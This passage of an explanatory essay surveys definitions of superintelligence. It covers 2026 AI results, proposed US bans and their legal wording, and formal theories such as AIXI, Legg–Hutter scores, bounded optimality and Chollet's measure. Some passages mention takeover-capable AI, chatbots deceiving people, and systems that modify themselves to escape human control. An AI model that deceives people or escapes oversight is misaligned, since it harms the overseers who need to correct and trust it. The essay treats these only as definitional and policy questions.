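Some people who worry about an AI takeover use a larger margin still. They call a system an "overwhelming superintelligence" if it is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole, and a moderate superintelligence if it is merely smarter than any person. They draw this distinction because they think people could perhaps build the moderate kind, under careful control, without everyone dying. In their view, an overwhelming superintelligence could outthink any precautions, and even a subtle mismatch between its goals and ours could have extreme consequences.

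This has the right emphasis if takeover is the concern, but whether a system can overwhelm us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence. The same system might take over a country with badly secured computers and fail in one with good security. People have also conquered large parts of the world without being much smarter than everybody else. Some therefore prefer the term "takeover-capable AI", which leaves out intelligence.

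### The record of late 2026

AI's best results by this time were in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* lists several, including OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need for a basic type of logic problem. Experts had failed to settle these questions for years, in some cases decades.

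According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. That equals about 100 years of non-stop work by a single agent, far less than the 300,000 years available to DeepMind's imaginary team. Tens of thousands of mathematicians have never worked on that problem together, so nobody knows whether they would have solved it. But these proofs probably came closer to meeting DeepMind's standard in a single field than anything else AI had done by then.

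AI did less well in forecasting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

In programming, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 grades AI-written changes to software by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison that Anthropic published in November. Maintainers also reject many changes by skilled humans, so without scores for human programmers on the same tasks, 49.1% could be above or below the level of a good professional. The result does show that people can still often see what's wrong with the model's work.

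| A system is superintelligent if it is ... | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (Bostrom) | Far ahead on some mathematical problems, no lead in forecasting | No |
| better than tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology, and ten times faster (*From AGI to ASI*) | Ten forecasters kept level with the best bots | No |
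| as good alone as with human help (*From AGI to ASI*) | People still find faults in its code | No |
| efficient relative to all humanity (Arbital) | People still find faults in its code | No |
| a better leader than any person with AI help (Altman) | No one has compared them | None |
| ahead of the best human by twice the gap between best and median (AI Futures Project) | No lead in forecasting; most fields lack a scale | No |
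| overwhelmingly smarter than humanity | Ten forecasters kept level with the best bots | No |

Within days of the AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers had posted simpler proofs, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The AI's goal was to find a proof, not the simplest one, so the simpler proofs don't show that it made a mistake. But they are some further evidence that human help was useful to people who wanted to understand the result.

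These definitions mostly agree because it's easy to show that a system isn't superintelligent. It's enough to find a few important tasks where it has no lead. Showing that a system is superintelligent would be much harder, and the definitions would probably stop agreeing. Human obsolescence has the practical advantage that researchers could test for it. They could give the same problems to a system alone and to the same system with a team of experts, and see whether the experts helped. They couldn't run a similar test for DeepMind's 2010 team. But by the time the experts stopped helping, the system might have been dangerous for years.

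### Forbidding it by law

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes its central demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The statement describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. That description is definite enough for a petition, because people can oppose building superintelligence without agreeing on exactly where it begins, just as they can oppose dangerous driving without agreeing on which speeds are dangerous.

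American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person couldn't tell what it prohibits. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 provides for up to 20 years in prison, so its wording matters a great deal, but published descriptions of the bill differ.

In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar counted an AI as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. After they introduced the bill, Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, described the definition as covering a system that *beats* human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,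 described it as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

The choice between "match" and "beat" affects which systems count as superintelligent. The bots in Wilson's comparison matched professional forecasters but didn't beat them, so in that domain they would pass under "match" and fail under "beat". Most writers use AGI to mean a system that merely matches people, so the summary's version would have banned AGI under another name. None of these wordings specifies which humans count. If the standard is the average adult, the best models of 2026 arguably match it already across a broad range of tasks. The summary also assigns a new federal agency to supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so a judge who chose the average adult as the baseline might be ordering companies to destroy products they already sell.

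The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This avoids having to choose a human baseline and directly describes what people fear. A system that was hopeless at most tasks but could design and release a plague would fall under it. But nobody can test directly whether a system could overthrow humanity, so prosecutors would have to argue from smaller abilities.

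The sponsors seem to have noticed this problem. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Specialists can test the weapons criterion. "Deceiving humans" is far too broad unless the bill narrows it, because ordinary chatbots sometimes deceive people.

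Another weakness of any definition based on ability is that a company finds out what a model can do only after training it, when it may already have broken the law. The company does know beforehand roughly how much computation the training will take, so the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, as Stan reports. This threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to what makes a model dangerous.

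An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, separates the two kinds of definition more carefully. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, it calls an AI a superintelligence only if it has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The AI must operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The bill doesn't punish anyone for building a superintelligence, so it can use words like "potentially" and "plausibly" that would be hard to settle in a criminal trial. Developers who train a system with more than 10²⁶ operations must take part in a testing programme, and they face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refuse. The vague definition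 is used only to determine what the programme looks out for and reports to Congress.

Computing thresholds go out of date. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that improved methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and perhaps six. At a factor of three, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. Systems below a fixed threshold can therefore become more capable every year. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress has to approve it.

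A ban on superintelligence could probably work if the law used the word to state its purpose and defined violations by things inspectors can check, such as the amount of computation and tests for particular dangerous abilities. Lawmakers would have to keep updating those limits. I don't know of a definition of superintelligence that could do both, because the clear ones describe contests that nobody can hold and the testable ones might be met only when it is too late.

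### "Super Intelligence" as a brand

In September 2026 the United States government started using "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general. Donald Trump said at the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reports. A week later he signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as "ushering in" a new era.

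The order's definition has no human baseline. It covers everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence, meaning any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That includes spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

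The new name had appeared in a diplomatic announcement a few days before Trump signed the order. After the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of SI, while the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both statements, which are otherwise nearly identical. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement doesn't use it.

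The different names needn't delay the talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November, and the governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Officials can report an accident without deciding whether the system involved was superintelligent. A treaty banning superintelligence would be much harder to negotiate, because as the White House uses the word, the treaty would ban all AI. Negotiators would have to write their own definition, and like everyone else they would have to choose a baseline and a margin.

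Companies used the word before the government did. Meta has its Superintelligence Labs, Sutskever's company is Safe Superintelligence, and the startup whose system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is Physical Superintelligence. These names are reasonable as names for a goal. But "super" can also mean "better than", and people increasingly use "superintelligence" for systems that outdo most humans at a few tasks.

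Not everyone has adopted the official change. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Giella found both terms in use on federal websites. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence", but he didn't say how high that bar is.

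## The theoretical maximum of intelligence

The definitions so far concern where superintelligence begins, but *From AGI to ASI* also proposes where it ends. It puts AGI and superintelligence on a continuum whose endpoint is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. On this view, no agent can be more intelligent than AIXI, so maximal intelligence has an exact meaning.

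This is the strongest case for a defined endpoint because it rests on a formula and a proof. The formula also addresses Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem that nobody can list every goal or decide how much each one counts, by covering every goal a computer program could set and giving each a weight.

### Scoring an agent in every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter compared dozens of definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that sentence mathematically.

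An *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. On each turn the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical *reward*. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but the task that earns the reward can be anything from guessing coin tosses to winning at chess.

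A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent would do after any possible history. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and with fair coins it wins half the time. An agent with a better policy would keep count and switch to guessing two if the coins seemed biased towards heads. How an agent produces its policy doesn't matter in this theory. Legg and Hutter accept that even a gigantic look-up table would be intelligent if it performed well enough, so they would reject Maudlin's argument about such tables.

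To get a single score, Legg and Hutter had to combine an agent's results in infinitely many environments. They couldn't weight the environments equally, because infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity. They therefore give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but for k = 5 it gives 58, which a test would mark wrong.

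Their measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of results could produce them. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

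The result is the Legg–Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's score |
| π | The agent's policy |
| μ | One particular environment |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| K(μ) | The Kolmogorov complexity of μ, in bits |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ: 1/2 for one bit, 1/4 for two, 1/8 for three |
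| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to earn in μ, averaged over any chance events |
| Σ | Add up the results for all the environments |

Deep Blue has a very low score because it earns a lot of reward in chess and hardly any elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learning program would score higher. Their example keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. This works at least a little in a vast number of environments, including many of the simplest ones, which have the most weight. The no-free-lunch theorem that LeCun cited does not apply here, since it assumes that every environment has the same weight.

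### How AIXI works

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Because its environment is unknown, it starts with a *universal prior*, which assigns a probability to every computable environment, with simpler ones getting higher probabilities. It updates these probabilities as it receives observations.

Suppose, for example, that the coin game has only two possible environments. In one the coins are fair, and in the other each coin lands heads 90% of the time. The fair version's program is two bits shorter, so it starts out four times as probable, at 80% against 20%. Guessing one head is then worth about 44 cents on average and guessing two heads about 36 cents, so AIXI guesses one.

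Both coins come up heads, which had a probability of 25% if they were fair and 81% if they were biased. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching probability of two heads gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for fair coins and 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162 for biased ones, so the probability of bias has risen from 20% to about 45%. Guessing two heads is now worth about 50 cents and guessing one only 36, so AIXI switches to guessing two. The real AIXI does the same calculation for infinitely many environments.

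The coin game needs no planning, because a guess doesn't affect later tosses. In most environments, what an agent does now changes what it can do next. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn, while climbing earns nothing that turn but a much larger reward the next. AIXI considers every sequence of actions it could take and everything that might happen in response, then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward.

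AIXI decides when to explore in the same way. It has no built-in curiosity, but what it learns from trying something new can bring benefits later, and it weighs these like any others. It stops experimenting once it is sure enough about its environment.

Someone still has to choose how far into the future to count an agent's rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns only 0.2 per turn during 80 turns of exploration and 1.0 per turn afterward. After 100 turns, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up after 640 turns and stays ahead from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

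A common way to weigh early rewards against late ones is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every turn of delay. At 5% per turn, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten turns away and 0.004 if it is a hundred turns away. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a percentage by admitting only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that the trade-off between early and late rewards has no uniquely best solution when a task has no fixed length. AIXI is therefore a family of agents, one for each horizon, and even with a fixed horizon two actions can tie for best.

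### Best on average

The Legg–Hutter score is the reward an agent would expect in an environment chosen at random, with simpler environments more likely to be chosen. AIXI's planning maximises this same expected reward, so no agent can score higher. The proof is sound, but this part of it is close to true by definition. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, since they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. The evidence that the score measures *intelligence* comes from the survey of definitions, so it supports a claim about what the word means.

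The proof doesn't establish that AIXI does best in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each one in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player has learned to say yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. AIXI would presumably say yes because it has had no warning, while a player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

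No agent could avoid all such cases. If one environment gives a lifetime of reward for turning left at the start and another gives the same for turning right, and the two look identical beforehand, every agent must fail in one of them. AIXI chooses the turn that loses the least expected reward, given the weights it assigns to the environments.

### Changing the reference machine

These weights depend on the choice of *reference machine*, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs, because its language affects how long the shortest program for an environment is. For example, a machine with a built-in command for drawing circles can draw one with a shorter program than a machine without that command.

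A simple example shows the effect. Suppose there are only two environments, and in each the agent makes a single choice. One rewards turning left and the other rewards turning right. Agent P always turns left and agent Q always turns right, so each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. On machine M, the left environment has a complexity of 1 bit and the right one 3 bits. On machine N, these values are reversed.

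| | Weight of left environment | Weight of right environment | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine M | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Machine N | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

P is four times as intelligent as Q when measured with machine M, and the ratio is reversed with machine N. The choice of machine also changes the endpoint, because no agent in this tiny world can do better than P on M or Q on N, so the two machines have opposite AIXIs.

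The usual reply relies on the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can imitate any other, given a suitable translation program. If that program is *c* bits long, switching machines adds at most *c* bits to the complexity of anything, however complicated. In the toy case, a two-bit translation in each direction would explain the whole effect. Each weight changes by a factor of 4, so the ratio between them changes by a factor of 16, from 4:1 to 1:4. If the right environment had needed 10 bits on machine M, its weight would have been 1/512 of the left one's, and such short translations couldn't have reversed the order.

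The theorem guarantees that *c* is fixed, but *c* need not be small. A translation program of only 100 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, such a loose bound hardly restricts them.

The choice of reference machine matters much less for pure prediction. A system that predicts a sequence with a universal prior makes only a limited number of mistakes if a program generates the sequence, and a different reference machine adds at most a fixed number more. A hundred extra mistakes are trivial over a billion predictions. A predictor also sees the right answer after every guess, while an agent sees only the results of what it does. An agent that never opens a door never finds out what was behind it, and it can't recover from some mistakes.

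Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as everyone chose a simple machine.

### Bad universal priors

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Hutter co-wrote the paper, whose results are the most damaging to his own theory.

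"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" has as its main construction the "dogmatic prior". For any policy a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, one can build a reference machine on which a punishing environment has a very short program. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI gives more prior weight to environments with shorter programs, so it can start out 99% sure that it is in this one. It sees no evidence against this belief while it does nothing, because the environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent acts. Acting has only a 1% chance of leading to any reward. So if doing nothing yields a reward above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI does nothing, and it never learns that its belief was false.

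The same trick can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than random guessing, which gets half right on average.

Leike and Hutter concluded from this that, whatever machine is used for scoring, an AIXI built with some other machine scores as close as one likes to the minimum. They also concluded that any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, gets nearly the maximum score on some machine. If the agent has a finite lifetime, all policies even tie for the highest score on some machine, because it scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that they make no difference.

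They also showed that dominance can't define the endpoint. Dominance made it possible to rank a superintelligence above people without choosing weights, but no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards what one of them does where they differ and punishes the alternative. AIXI therefore doesn't dominate a person, or even Deep Blue, in this sense. Bostrom's definition avoids this result only because it is limited to domains *of interest*, which exclude environments designed to punish any behavior that differs from Deep Blue's.

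It is hard to find a rule that excludes all of these reference machines, even if they are contrived. The one that makes all policies equal is easy to rule out because it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime, which is a strange property for a computer. The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. It could pass even a rule that requires short translation programs between each acceptable machine and some standard one. If it leaves a chance of one in a thousand for everything except the threat, it needs only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translation in the other direction has to describe the policy that the dogmatic machine protects, but this description is very short if the policy is "do nothing". Such a rule also requires someone to pick the standard machine, which is again the problem of choosing a reference machine. An attempt to find the most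 natural machines by how easily each one imitates the others failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. Leike and Hutter cite a version that eventually does about as well as possible, on average over time, whatever reference machine it started with. But it has to try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because no agent could then do better.

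The score is still meaningful. Nobody would deliberately build an agent with a dogmatic prior, and a flexible learner may well outscore Deep Blue under sensible reference machines. A rough scale remains useful despite some disagreement about weights, as a price index does, but a unique endpoint requires agreement on them. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory". Each combination of reference machine and horizon has a maximum, but the agent that reaches it may differ from one machine to another.

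### Worlds that nobody lives in

One could choose the reference machine by looking at the world we live in, and there is a separate reason to do so. The score covers every computable environment, and hardly any of them resemble ours. An environment whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a realistic hospital would surely take far more bits, so an agent could be very bad at medicine and lose almost nothing. Success in the particular environment that contains us barely affects the score, although a general ability to learn in complex environments does, because there are a great many of them.

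Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how people would score. Much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and they suggest that people may do less well than some machine learning algorithms. If AGI means human level and nobody knows the human score, AGI has no known position on the continuum, and neither does a superintelligence that is supposed to be far above it. *From AGI to ASI* says that it does not use the score literally, and in practice it defines both terms by comparison with people.

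It considers restricting the Legg–Hutter score to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A less strict version would choose a reference machine on which worlds like ours have shorter programs. Both versions require people to decide which tasks matter, which the original score had seemed to make unnecessary.

AIXI's observations partly solve this problem, because they quickly rule out environments that don't look like ours. An AIXI agent in a hospital would soon stop planning for most other environments. This helps the agent, but its score still includes how well it would have done in those environments.

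*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects at an earlier step. It welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. The objection is reasonable, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, and Legg and Hutter use it to set how much success in each environment counts towards the score. A doctor may think that a rare disease is unlikely and still care a great deal about treating it well. Legg and Hutter answer that these weights reward agents, on average, for using the razor properly. That is a good reason to favour simple environments in a test of reasoning, but not a reason to think that they matter more.

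### An endpoint that nobody can compute

No computer can calculate the Legg–Hutter score or run AIXI. Finding the shortest program for something requires trying all the shorter ones, but some of those never stop running, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that any program could exploit. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so practical tests look for a limited number. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could have built a sequence that followed an obvious rule and still counted as random. Legg and Hutter think researchers should likewise keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests.

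In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a practical test of universal intelligence has been difficult. One approach is to generate random programs, use them as environments and average an agent's results across them. Another replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time, so that a computer can calculate it.

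Uncomputability doesn't prevent the maximum from existing, and Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to it. Rewards in the distant future add very little to the score, so a machine could store what AIXI would do for enough of the early turns and then do anything afterwards. Absolute zero is similar, since no refrigerator can reach it but some get very close.

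The comparison fails in one respect, because a thermometer can show how far a refrigerator is from absolute zero, but nobody can work out how far an agent is from AIXI. The proof that a suitable table of actions exists also doesn't show how to fill it in. According to *From AGI to ASI*, some algorithms get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. What a physical machine could achieve is a separate question.

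### An agent outside its world

AIXI also can't consider the possibility that it exists. Its hypotheses include only environments that a computer could simulate, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them contains an AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI's situation to that of someone playing a video game who watches a screen and presses buttons but never suspects that the game is running her brain (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*). AIXI could have a hypothesis in which smashing a certain computer ends all its rewards, but it has no hypothesis in which that computer makes its choices. A real machine is part of the world, so anything from a power cut to a new line of code can change how it makes decisions.

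One possible fix is for the agent to predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter found that such an agent's predictions can fail even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. The failure requires a specially chosen, uncomputable series of actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose one. They also found a mathematical adjustment that removes the problem in environments without chance events.

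The gap matters most when there is more than one such agent. Suppose two players each list the strategies the other might be using and work out the best reply to that list. The first player's best reply may not be on the second player's list. If the second player adds it, the second player's own best reply changes, and may now be missing from the first player's list. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues look for a set of hypotheses that already contains the best replies to itself (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025).

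Their agents form beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, its environment and any other agents. To stop the lists from growing forever, they use an imaginary device from earlier work, a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that can consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering such questions at random. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the oracle can be replaced by a universal predictor that can reason about agents who use that same predictor. With either tool, an agent can consistently predict others who are predicting it.

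This is a substantial repair, and *From AGI to ASI* cites it as one. But it doesn't restore a single endpoint, because agents inside the world face a question that AIXI could ignore. Suppose two exact copies of an agent must separately choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both refuse, they get 1 each. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each copy gets more by refusing, whatever the other does, so an agent that considers only what its choice *causes* will refuse, and the pair will get 1 each. An agent that treats its choice as *evidence* of what its copy will do expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from refusing, so it cooperates.

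Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on the evidential rule. They argue that it allows new ways to cooperate and fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another. Philosophers have debated the two rules for decades, and until someone settles the debate, there are at least two candidates for the best possible agent in a world that contains copies of it.

The embedded agents still begin with a prior that favours simple universes, so they inherit the problem of choosing a reference machine. They also have unlimited computing power, so they have no reason to want a faster processor. Wyeth and Hutter regard this unlimited power as the serious limitation of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improving itself.

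### Bennett's charge of dualism

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that the problem extends beyond AIXI. Descartes held that an immaterial mind controls the body through a gland in the brain. Bennett sees a similar dualism in the idea of an intelligent program that acts on the world through hardware. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so the same file could play chess on one machine and produce gibberish on another. He concludes that claims about the intelligence of software alone cannot be objective, and cites Leike and Hutter's results as an example.

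Bennett is right about software, but the Legg–Hutter score applies to policies, meaning the behaviour that results once hardware has interpreted the software. Running a program on a different computer may produce a different policy, but each policy's score stays the same. The reference machine that Leike and Hutter worried about instead determines how much weight each environment gets in the score. Bennett treats this machine and the computer running the program as one, so his diagnosis doesn't quite fit their results, even though both support his conclusion that claims about AIXI's supremacy are relative.

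Bennett offers his own upper limit in place of AIXI. He describes a mind as part of its environment, and identifies intelligence with learning the right behaviour from as few examples as possible. His ideal learner picks the "weakest" rule that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the least, rather than the simplest. After seeing that 2, 4, 6 and 8 are acceptable answers, it would choose "any even number" over "any even number below ten". He proves that this gives the best chance of handling new cases correctly. The limit also depends on the learner's vocabulary, the set of facts about the world that it can represent, and is highest when the vocabulary includes everything. Bennett concedes that the limit is therefore unattainable in practice, since any system we can build has a finite vocabulary.

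Bennett calls this limit objective because it doesn't depend on how anyone writes the rules down. But the proof assumes that every task is equally likely. He defends this by arguing that any other assumption would mean that the world prefers some goals to others. People do prefer some goals, and a learner designed for the tasks they care about could beat his ideal learner at those tasks.

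## The best possible mind for given resources

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is an unfair standard for a physical machine, which runs on particular hardware and has limited time to act. A physical machine might still reach the highest intelligence possible within those limits, and computer scientists defined a maximum of this kind precisely in the 1990s.

### The best program for a machine

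A chess program can find the best move in any position by following every line of play to the end, but this may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, as Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Under tournament rules the program would run out of time on its first move and lose every game, so a program that plays decent moves quickly is better.

Russell and Subramanian, writing in 1995, therefore looked for the best *program* and not the best moves. An agent has *bounded optimality* if it runs the program that scores highest on its machine:

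l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over every program l that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the average score that program l earns on machine M in a set of environments E, where more likely environments carry more weight. "Argmax" selects the program with the highest average.

A machine with limited memory must have a best possible program for a given task, because it can hold only a finite number of different programs. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes (67,108,864 bits) of program memory, which allows 2^67,108,864 possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected result against a given group of grandmasters, though nobody knows which.

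They could find the answer in simpler cases, such as a mail-sorting machine that must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In their model, a program chooses from ready-made procedures, and slower procedures usually give better results. In one example, the first procedure takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the deadline is fixed, the best program runs the highest-earning procedure that finishes in time.

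| Machine | Deadline | Best procedure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 seconds | The 2-second one | 0.2 |
| Original | 6 seconds | The 5-second one | 0.5 |
| Twice as fast | 3 seconds | The 5-second one, now 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Twice as fast | 6 seconds | The 7-second one, now 3.5 | 0.7 |

Which program is best, and how well it does, depends on the speed of the hardware and the measure of success. A good mail sorter, for example, is accurate, rejects few letters and avoids jams. If only jams counted, the best program would reject every letter immediately.

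Bounded optimality therefore defines a best possible mind, and so an end state, once someone has chosen a machine, a set of environments and a measure of performance. If any of the three is missing, "the best possible mind" has no definite meaning.

The best possible program for a machine can also fall short of superintelligence. A pocket calculator running its best possible program would still be hopeless at diplomacy, while a mediocre program in a large data centre might be better at it than most people. Even a superintelligence could be using its hardware badly.

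Russell and Subramanian assume that the machine stays the same, but a capable AI might rent more computers or design better chips. The definition can cover this if the new hardware counts as part of the environment. The best program for the original machine would then be one that expands at the right time and in the right way. That program would be optimal from the start, even though it might keep changing for centuries.

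They also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. Roughly, a program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would match the best program for the original machine on hard enough problems. Engineers have a better chance of achieving this, but many programs can satisfy it, so it doesn't single out an endpoint.

### Chollet's ball

Bounded optimality judges a system only by its results, while François Chollet's measure also takes into account the built-in knowledge and training data the system needed to get them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that engineers can use either one to give a system as much skill as they like. We can infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent because she had to learn the game with abilities that would also serve for other things, but a chess program's skill may reflect only the intelligence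 of its programmers.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. His full formula averages over a chosen range of tasks and over different ways of learning each one, but its core is a ratio:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system already knew about the task, and *experience* is the relevant information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond the examples the system learned from. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter defined complexity. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, but one needed four times as much prior knowledge and experience in total, that system scores a quarter as much.

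In a 2026 post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet rejected talk of future AI with an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Eventually the ball is so nearly spherical that further work hardly matters. On Towell's reading, Chollet thinks that people are already close to this bound.

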